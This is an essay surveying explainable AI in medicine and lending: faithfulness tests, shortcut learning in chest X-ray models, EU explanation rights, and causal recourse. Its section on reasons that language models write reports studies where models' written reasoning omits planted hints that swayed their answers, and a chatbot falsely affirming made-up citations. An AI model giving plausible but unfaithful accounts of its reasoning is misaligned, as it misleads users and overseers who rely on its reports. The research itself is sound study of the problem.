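In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to that thing, more than the model's complexity. Doctors already know a lot about how the look of a skin lesion relates to cancer, so a neural network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. A network said to detect sexual orientation from faces has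 no comparable evidence behind it, and making its calculations easier to follow would not provide any.

The asthma rule was perfectly readable, but link uncertainty describes its problem well. The evidence connected asthma with survival under the care that patients were receiving, not with survival at home. Sullivan's argument supports looking for evidence outside the model, but that evidence doesn't have to be a causal explanation. A trial comparing admission with home care would also help.

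The philosopher Juan Durán wants explanations of AI outputs in medicine to meet the standards of scientific explanation. They should state what needs explaining, what explains it and how the two are related. A list of influential inputs doesn't do this, because an entry such as "glucose: +0.30" leaves out the relation between glucose and the disease. But Durán and Karin Jongsma have also argued that doctors can trust a model that is reliable enough, even without such an explanation. Someone could therefore accept Durán's standard for explanations and still reject the premise that people need an explanation to act.

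### Whether the missing reason is always causal

Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds, only one of them causal. Some rules identify a type of bacteria by its properties. Others follow from a definition. For example, a drug taken by mouth doesn't count as adequately administered if the patient's gut absorbs it poorly. Others state everyday facts, such as that male patients aren't pregnant. Clancey says that citing the property, definition or fact is enough to explain these rules. Rules with a causal basis, like the ones about tetracycline and steroids, need much more explanation.

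Many AI systems make decisions that depend on definitions or agreements. If everyone accepted one definition of spam, an email would be spam because it met the definition. If an insurer rejects a flood damage claim because the policy excludes floods, the reason is a clause in the contract, and the causes of the flood may be irrelevant. The premise that causal knowledge supplies the reason is more plausible for predictions about diseases and car crashes, where the outcome doesn't depend on what people have agreed to call it.

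A causal explanation can be satisfying but wrong. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial infection because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey reports that biological research has discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember the rule. The rule is useful whether or not the explanation is true, so its success doesn't show that the explanation is true.

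A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey was more sceptical of justifications in general. The MYCIN researchers had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey now preferred to call it a design rationale, which records the goals behind a rule and what was wrong with the previous version. People can come up with any number of rationales for or against the same rule as circumstances change.

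This is a serious problem for the premise, but some causal explanations can pass tests that a mere rationale can't. If intensive care explains why asthma patients survived, those who didn't receive it should have done worse than similar patients who did. Researchers can check the records for this, adjusting for how ill the patients were. An untested causal explanation gives a user much less reason to rely on an output.

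### People who need the computation

Some people, most obviously developers, need an accurate account of the model, however much they know about the field. Once developers knew that the asthma rule was dangerous, they still had to find the weight that needed changing.

Auditors also need to know which features a model uses. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A lung expert would have no reason to suspect this without examining the models. Grote adds that doctors who don't know which features a model uses can't easily tell when to overrule it. But knowing the features doesn't guarantee that a model will work in another hospital.

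People who want to contest a decision may also need to know how it was computed. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) points out that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning. For example, Dana, the loan applicant without a safety deposit box, could agree that the bank's file is accurate but object that a box shouldn't be worth 40 points. To make this objection, Dana needs to know how the model scores a box, which an economist's account of why people repay loans wouldn't reveal.

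These cases are consistent with the claim that a description of the computation is not enough, but they rule out the stronger claim that users don't need one. Jaimini and Sheth come close to making that stronger claim when they reserve the word "explainability" for domain explainability.

#### Models that people can read

According to Grote, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others consider post hoc explanations misleading and recommend using models that are interpretable by design instead. LIME, for example, explains a complex model's output by fitting a simple model to approximate the complex one. The explanation is wrong wherever the two models' outputs differ, and if they never differed, people could use the simple model on its own.

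The philosopher Boris Babic makes a similar complaint in *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2022 panel discussion. He imagines a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who explains the decision by saying that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk's explanation may fit the judge's decisions but have nothing to do with how the judge made them.

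Whether readable models are accurate enough depends on the task. They did well on the pneumonia data, a table of 46 named features. Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Grote thinks very simple models may not be feasible in medicine and prefers a compromise combining deep learning with readable parts. One such network analyses mammograms using a method modelled on how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

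A readable model avoids the faithfulness problem, but the asthma rule shows that it doesn't give the reasons Clancey and Swartout found missing.

### What European law asks for

In 2025, the EU's highest court considered how much of a computation a company has to disclose. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that covered.

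In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that a company can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

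Like Jaimini and Sheth, the court concluded that a full description of an algorithm can fail as an explanation, but its reason was different. It objected that people can't understand such a description, and it required a clearer account of what the company did with the data. A company could comply without explaining why a given fact makes somebody less likely to pay.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. If an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. That date may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone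 the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman argues that organisations must be able to explain their important decisions but not necessarily the AI systems that contribute to them. The solution is to give the system a role in which the final decision doesn't rest on its output. Buijsman gives three examples:

- **Sepsis:** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down, but doesn't say whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides on the basis of the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the system.
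- **Insurance:** A system scores claims, and the insurer automatically pays those with high scores. An employee examines the rest without help from the system and can give reasons for any rejection. Nobody needs to contest an approval.
- **Breast screening:** One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either of them flags a scan, the patient goes to hospital for further tests.

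Buijsman is much more doubtful about systems that recommend a decision and leave a person to check it. Experiments suggest that people often follow such recommendations too readily or ignore good ones, and they may be unable to give their own reasons afterwards.

Under this proposal, doctors explain their own diagnoses. This avoids the problem that a medically sound explanation may be unrelated to what a model computed. Medical knowledge belongs in a doctor's explanation because the doctor used it to reach the diagnosis, although doctors can also misreport their reasoning. The proposal depends on doctors remaining able to judge which tests a patient needs.

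The screening example fits the proposal less well than the other two. A radiologist can explain the eventual diagnosis, but the decision to send someone for further tests may rest on the AI system alone. Buijsman acknowledges that this decision is also high-stakes, because false alarms can be very costly. A patient who asks why she has to come back may be told only that the system flagged her scan.

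## When a true account of the domain misreports the model

A medical explanation can be correct and convince the doctor who reads it without being the reason for the model's output. This is the most serious objection to domain explanation, because a specialist who used medical expertise to check the explanation would confirm that it was right and miss the problem.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

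Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can be plausible (convincing) without being faithful (accurate about the model's reasoning), or faithful without being plausible. A developer could train a second program on human-written explanations, then use it to add a few sentences to each of the model's decisions. The sentences would sound sensible but have no connection to the model's computation. Conversely, "The score is high because of a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray" could be accurate, and a doctor might still dismiss it as a software fault.

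Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe the same danger in medicine, where a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes.

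Readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because if they could, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights played no part in producing the output.

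A better test is to change the input and run the model again. Researchers delete the parts that the explanation cites, or delete everything else. If f(x) is the model's score for input x, they can calculate:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the cited parts)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the cited parts alone)

A faithful explanation of a high score should have large comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero. Few explanations will pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as either present or absent.

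### The mark and the shadow

Suppose a network estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. The hospital that supplied the training data X-rayed its sickest patients with a portable scanner that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image, and the network has learned to respond to the mark. A language model adds a sentence to each score, and for one patient it writes, "A shadow in the lower right lung suggests pneumonia." The patient does have this shadow, and pneumonia does cause such shadows.

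A tester edits the image to make three more versions and runs the network on all four:

| Image | Score for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Mark and shadow (the original) | 0.91 |
| Shadow, no mark | 0.12 |
| Mark, no shadow | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.11 |

Removing the shadow lowers the score by 0.01, so the sentence about the shadow has a comprehensiveness of 0.01. Removing the mark lowers the score by 0.79, so the sentence has a sufficiency of 0.79 if we count the unmarked image as "the cited parts alone". Both figures are about as bad as they could be. A sentence about the mark would have a comprehensiveness of 0.79 and a sufficiency of 0.01.

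A doctor who believed the sentence would expect the next patient with such a shadow to get a high score too. If that patient's X-ray came from a scanner that leaves no mark, the score would be 0.12, and the doctor might conclude that this shadow was harmless. A third patient, with healthy lungs and a marked image, would score 0.90 and might be given unnecessary antibiotics. The sentence was true of the first patient's lungs, which belong in the world row of the grid of explanation targets, but the doctor used it to predict the model's scores.

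The tester needs all four images. Suppose that the network gave 0.91 whenever it detected either the mark or the shadow. Removing only one would not change the score, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that neither mattered. The tester should also paint over random patches of the same size, in case the editing itself affects the score.

### Shortcuts in real X-ray models

Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that happened to go with the right answer in its training data. The asthma rule similarly came from how hospitals treated patients.

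Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then measured its AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5:

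| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |

The network did much better on data from the two hospitals together than on data from either alone. Most patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai and most patients without it were at the NIH, so recognising the hospital helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861.

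To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When 5% of the patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own X-rays but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on just 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance.

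Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps suggested that it often used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The same cue was therefore available to the pneumonia model, but they did not remove the token to see whether the pneumonia scores changed.

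DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran an experiment of that kind on Covid-19 models like the ones Grote described. As was common at the time, they combined two unrelated collections of X-rays. The 408 positive images included many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH. The networks could therefore use any difference between the collections to predict the disease. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

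Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of Covid-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and nearly all had smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the score.

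The networks probably used real signs of disease as well as shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to redraw negative images as positive ones, and it changed both the markers and the cloudiness of the lungs, so the images did contain real signs of disease to learn from. They estimate that such signs accounted for a minority of the original networks' performance. An explanation that mentioned only the lungs would have been partly faithful, which is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

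Testing a model at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model may learn to detect the tube, which would work in any hospital's archive. In an emergency department, the same model could miss the patients who most need help, because they don't have a tube yet. In the archive, "This patient has a collapsed lung" would be true of every case in which the model had only found a tube.

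Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the answer in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Adding images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcuts as a major reason the first year of the pandemic produced so few clinically usable models.

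### Reasons that language models write

The older X-ray networks produced only scores, so someone had to add the medical reasons. Newer models that take both images and text write the reasons themselves. *CheXthought* (2026) blacked out the part of each X-ray containing the relevant finding and asked models to interpret what was left. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model, still reported fluid around the lungs in 75% of such cases and a collapsed lung in 41.6%. It never did so for an enlarged heart. Fluid can leave traces outside the blacked-out area, so some of the 75% may be legitimate, but a doctor reading the model's account couldn't tell which cases those were.

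Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that we should expect this, because a model asked to explain an answer just produces more text, without a record of the computation behind the answer. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, and it wrongly replied that they were.

The argument is weaker when a model writes its reasons before its answer, because the answer then depends partly on the text already written, and the reasons can affect it. But Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation may change the decision, so someone who wants to know why a model normally gives an answer can't assume that it decides the same way when it has to explain itself.

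#### Planting a hint

In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that features added to prompts, such as a suggestion that a certain answer was correct, could sway a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. They concluded that the written steps are useful but that people shouldn't rely on them alone.

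Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models. One of their hints said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer different from the one the model had given without the hint. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. For every type of hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases.

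In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 larger models in December 2025. The models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Among those with full data, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates don't measure faithfulness directly, because they include trials in which the hint didn't affect the answer, and a model that ignores a hint has little reason to mention it. Mehta also identified mentions by searching for keywords.

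When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta infers that they had seen the hints and left them out. But the question was leading, and the models could have looked back at the prompt. When Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, they always did so in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none, so the instruction itself produced false explanations.

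Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation can leave something out and still be faithful in what it includes. In cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the hint, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model, which means that the written steps had contributed to the original answer. They also had the models answer many times, and one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a technical tag or a pattern of black squares.

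They are right that a missing hint doesn't make every other step false, but that doesn't help a user much, because a user normally reads one explanation, not 16. If the sentence about the lung shadow had some effect on the score but the mark had far more, an explanation that left out the mark would still mislead the doctor about the next patient.

#### Checking the reason itself

Other experiments test a reason that the model has given. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked six small open models to choose between candidates with short written profiles and to say what was missing from one they had rejected. One model had to say which film's director died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* and said that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the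 model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its answer.

The results were mixed. With three of the models and four candidates per question, cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did. Rastogi found no clear effect with the other three models, or with the original three when there were six candidates. About 32% of the specific reasons cited a missing fact that was actually in the profile, an error a user could catch by reading the profile.

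*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning steps in these pairs were almost as similar as those in pairs with matching answers, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. Reasoning that fits both answers can't explain why the model chose one of them. But a similarity score could miss a single decisive sentence.

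The most encouraging results come from asking models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people considered important, so plausibility and faithfulness improved together. But Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model, and found that size stopped making a consistent difference once models were moderately capable. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that faithfulness also varies with the task. A good result on film reviews, for example, is therefore weak evidence about the reasons a model gives for medical answers.

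### Reporting the model and the field separately

One response is to give the doctor two statements, one about the model and one about the patient. The first might be "The score depended mainly on a mark in the corner of the image", and the second "The shadow in the lower right lung is typical of pneumonia". The doctor would then see that the score was unreliable and that the patient might still have pneumonia. Martens and colleagues draw the same distinction for loan decisions.

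The hard part is describing the model correctly. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that existing attribution methods often fail to identify the part of an X-ray that produced the answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested the heat maps of medical vision-language models in three ways, one of which was to cover each of 256 image patches in turn to see which mattered. Every one of these models failed at least one test, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three. Checking whether several methods agree is a partial safeguard at best, because they may all give the same wrong explanation, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?*

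Sarkar proposes a simpler version for language models. If a user asks for an explanation, the system should reply that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer, labelled as arguments. This removes the false claim about the model and keeps the medical argument, which the doctor can check. But the doctor learns nothing about what produced the answer, so a shortcut would stay hidden.

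### Naming what the explanation has to match

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want systems to give explanations in the language of the field, subject to strict conditions. They call their approach "Explanatory AI". Such an explanation can stand alone or accompany a technical account of the model. Where explainable AI asks how the model arrived at an output, Explanatory AI asks why the output makes sense to someone who has to act on it. They derived ten design principles from research on explanation and from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. This is close to what Jaimini and Sheth wanted from domain explanation, but Meske and colleagues separate five standards that an explanation may have to meet. The sentence about the lung shadow meets three of them:

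| Standard | Question | The shadow sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the user? | Yes |
| Fidelity | Does it match the thing it claims to represent? | No |
| Truthfulness | Is it factually correct? | Yes |
| Domain validity | Does it agree with accepted professional knowledge? | Yes |
| Actionability | Does it support a responsible decision? | Doubtful |

Fidelity has to be measured against a named "reference object". If the explanation accompanies another model's output, the reference object is that model's decision logic, and any factor the explanation presents as decisive must have been decisive. If the system only explains a subject, as a textbook does, the reference object is its sources. The shadow sentence would therefore be acceptable in a lesson on pneumonia but not next to the network's score.

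Under this rule, an explanation may also simplify by leaving out a minor factor, but it may never misreport by giving a reason that the reference object doesn't support. If nobody can verify a statement, the system should withhold it or mark it as unverified, and in high-stakes settings a person should confirm it. Checks should become stricter as the possible harm increases.

The rule is good, and it would have blocked the shadow sentence. Following it takes a lot of work, because someone has to test the model for each kind of reason it might give, and doctors will often get no explanation at all. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that their principles can also conflict. Simplifying an explanation for a trainee may remove an important qualification, and trainees are the least likely to notice that it is missing.

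Meske and colleagues illustrate the principles with mock-ups, which they have not tested on users. In one, an assistant recommends a type of wound dressing and cites the state of the tissue and the amount of fluid. These are sound clinical reasons, but the mock-up doesn't check whether a different wound would have changed the recommendation. Another mock-up checks a drug combination against a drug database, which is much easier than checking an explanation against a trained network.

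### Building the reasons into the model

Developers can also try to build a model that computes what the medical account describes, as Swartout did by having XPLAIN write a dosing program from causal facts. For X-rays, one network could measure findings that doctors recognise, such as shadows and fluid, and a formula based on medical knowledge could turn those measurements into a probability. "The shadow raised the score" would then be true of the formula.

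It might still mislead about the system as a whole, because the network that measures shadows could itself have learned to respond to the mark. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". They cite attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful. A developer would need to run the four-image test on the shadow measurements too.

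Cropping the images to show only the lungs would not reliably solve the problem, because the cues to the hospital were spread over most of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for their network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Restricting a model to named findings may also lower its accuracy. Some of that loss would be harmless, since accuracy that comes from recognising the hospital doesn't carry over to other hospitals. But the network might have learned a real sign of pneumonia that doctors haven't described, and a formula limited to known findings couldn't use it.

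## Advice for someone who wants a different outcome

Doctors mostly use an explanation to judge an output, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get a different decision. Researchers call advice on how to do that "recourse". Giving it requires causal knowledge of the world, because changing one thing in a person's life may change others.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

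Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better one. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. In symbols, with f for the model, x for the applicant's actual input and x′ for the changed one, the program's task is to:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = desired output

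The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on their model of law students' grades. For a student with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, they looked for the smallest change that would raise the predicted grade to the average. Plain squared distance led to a previous grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. Their preferred measure divides each change by how much that input typically varies and adds up the results. It left the previous grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

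Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual explanation requires that "all other variables had remained constant". People often can't change one thing in their lives without changing others, even though it is easy to change a single entry in a file, so the explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and explain to the public. They also had uses in mind that don't need a causal model, such as checking a file for mistakes.

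For another student, the smallest change was to have an exam score of 33.5 and be white. Nobody could follow this as advice, but it is good evidence that the model's prediction depended on race.

### A pay rise that also raises savings

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how causal relationships change the advice. In its example, a bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, 25,000 too low. If savings stay constant, the applicant needs a salary of 100,000.

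But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

savings ← 0.3 × salary + U

For this applicant, U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Each extra unit of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, for a total of 2.5. A salary rise of 10,000 is enough, because it adds 10,000 × 2.5 = 25,000 to the score.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
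| Salary up 25,000, savings constant | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Savings up 5,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Salary up 10,000, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

An applicant who got a rise of 25,000 would score 262,500, far more than necessary. The closest counterfactual in this example raises savings by 5,000. Karimi and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice as much effort as a pay rise of 10,000, but the comparison depends on how they measure effort. An applicant with a generous relative might find the 5,000 easier. The equation also leaves out time, and the extra 3,000 in savings that follows from the 10,000 pay rise would presumably take about a year to build up.

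Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. The closest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man was to be 38, so he would have had to wait six years. With the causal method, the advice was to wait one year and ask for 800 less in credit, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary advice took 39% more effort on average than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures assume the causal model is right, since the researchers used it both to find the advice and to evaluate it.

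Ignoring causes can also make advice fail, as in their example of a team choosing where to grow rice. Suppose a program predicts a good harvest for fields with at least 20 points, and the team's field has 19. The program adds 1 point for every 100 metres of altitude and 2 points for every degree of warmth. A counterfactual explanation would suggest a field 100 metres higher. But the higher field is about 1°C colder, so it scores only 18.

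Counterfactual explanations are sure to work as advice if the changes they suggest don't affect the model's other inputs. Saving another 5,000 in the loan example meets this condition, but changing salary or altitude doesn't. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) adds that a recommended action always provides an explanation too, because working out the action's effects shows which input would have been accepted. Knowing that input doesn't tell a person which action would produce it.

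The person must also be able to follow the advice. Karimi and colleagues distinguish inputs that never change, such as race, from inputs that change only through other inputs, such as a credit score, and inputs that people can act on, such as a bank balance. An action can also either add to the existing causes of an input or replace them. Someone who borrows 5,000 from relatives can still save 30% of their salary, so the loan adds to what they already save, whereas a heated greenhouse replaces the effect of altitude on temperature.

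### What the applicant has to leave alone

Advice based on the right causes can still mislead. If the applicant is told only that a salary of 85,000 is enough, they may get the pay rise but spend 5,000 of their savings, which brings the score back to 200,000.

Beckers therefore argues that an explanation meant to guide action should also name the things that nobody may interfere with. A better version would be: "A salary of 85,000 would be enough, given your initial deposit of 2,500, provided that you go on saving as you do now." This condition does not mean keeping savings constant, which would itself be an interference because savings normally rise with salary.

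Beckers makes the same point about explanations of what guarantees a loan. Savings of 45,001 guarantee approval whatever the salary. A salary of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 also lead to approval, but only if the applicant keeps the resulting savings of 40,000. An applicant who spent 20,000 of those savings would lose the loan and have good reason to be upset with the bank.

A salary can be a cause of a decision even when no other salary would have changed that decision. Suppose an applicant earns 250,000 and made an initial deposit of 50,000. The deposit alone is worth 250,000 points, so the bank would have approved the loan at any salary. Beckers still counts earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 as a cause of the approval, because 250,000 is enough without any savings and 200,000 isn't. This is useful to someone thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending their savings.

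Beckers proves that these different kinds of explanation become equivalent if no input affects another, so methods that treat inputs as independent can't distinguish between the explanations. The account assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which no bank has. It also explains only the bank's decision, so it helps people get a loan but doesn't show whether they can repay it.

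### Being accepted and being qualified

Dana, the loan applicant from the earlier example, could get the loan just by renting a safety deposit box, but would be no more likely to repay it.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which means getting a better decision, from improvement, which means becoming better qualified. In its main example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid, and the model admits everyone without symptoms. Vaccination prevents the infection that causes symptoms, but cough drops are an easier way to get in. Even the method of Karimi and colleagues, which considers causes among the inputs, recommends cough drops because it aims only for a different output.

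About 95% of the visitors the model turns away are infected. If they all take cough drops, the model admits them all and is right for only 5% of them. Once the hospital retrains the model on data that includes these visitors, the model rejects everyone who is unvaccinated, with or without symptoms. Cough drops then work only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those originally turned away.

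König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action that is likely enough to make the person qualified:

minimise cost(action) subject to P(qualified afterwards | do(action), what we know about the person) ≥ γ

Here γ is a target such as 0.95. This rules out cough drops and safety deposit boxes, because only causes of the real outcome can improve it.

The method has two versions. One needs only a causal graph with no hidden confounders, and uses the average effect of an action on a group of similar people. The other needs the full structural causal model and uses everything in the person's record. In the hospital example, 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are free of Covid, so the group version gives an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms a 91% chance of being healthy after vaccination. The individual version gives 99.5%, because the equations imply that only 9%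 of people react the wrong way to the vaccine, and an unvaccinated person who is ill isn't one of them.

That extra precision comes from an assumption. The same data would also fit a causal model in which 9% of people stay healthy regardless of vaccination and 9% fall ill regardless. The visitor's chance would then be about 90%. As in the example with two coins, no trial could distinguish the two causal models.

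#### The guarantee

König and colleagues also guarantee a minimum chance of acceptance, η. Suppose the model accepts anyone who scores above t. If its scores are accurate, the average score of people who take the recommended action equals their chance of being qualified, γ. Those it accepts score at most 1 and those it rejects score at most t, so:

γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice will be accepted. The guarantee requires correct causal knowledge and a model that stays accurate after people act. In the group version, an ordinary accurate model is enough if there are no hidden confounders and the training data include people like those who have followed the advice. The individual version needs a model that also takes the person's earlier record into account.

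König and colleagues tested the methods on simulated job applicants. A model predicted programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. These are the results for the individual versions with a target of 95%:

| Method | Became qualified | Accepted | Accepted after retraining on the same data | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
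| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse (Karimi and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

Applicants were advised to polish their GitHub profiles under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and to get a degree or more experience under the improvement method. Following the improvement advice took about 100 times as much effort as following causal recourse, so an applicant who only wants the interview may reasonably prefer to polish the profile. The advantage of improvement after the model was retrained also varied, and in a simulated Covid screening, counterfactual explanations still worked every time.

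The group version sometimes missed its target. In the Covid screening, advice with a target of 75% made only 61% of people healthy. The group version uses averages over a whole group, including people the model would have accepted anyway, and the people the model rejected may respond less well.

An employer could promise to honour its advice whatever happens to the model. But König and colleagues point out that if the advice doesn't improve anything, the employer is promising to make wrong decisions.

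### When many people follow the same advice

Even sound advice can stop working if enough people take it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an organisation retrains its model on people who followed its recommendations. If thousands of applicants use software to generate GitHub activity, the activity no longer indicates skill, and the next model gives it no weight.

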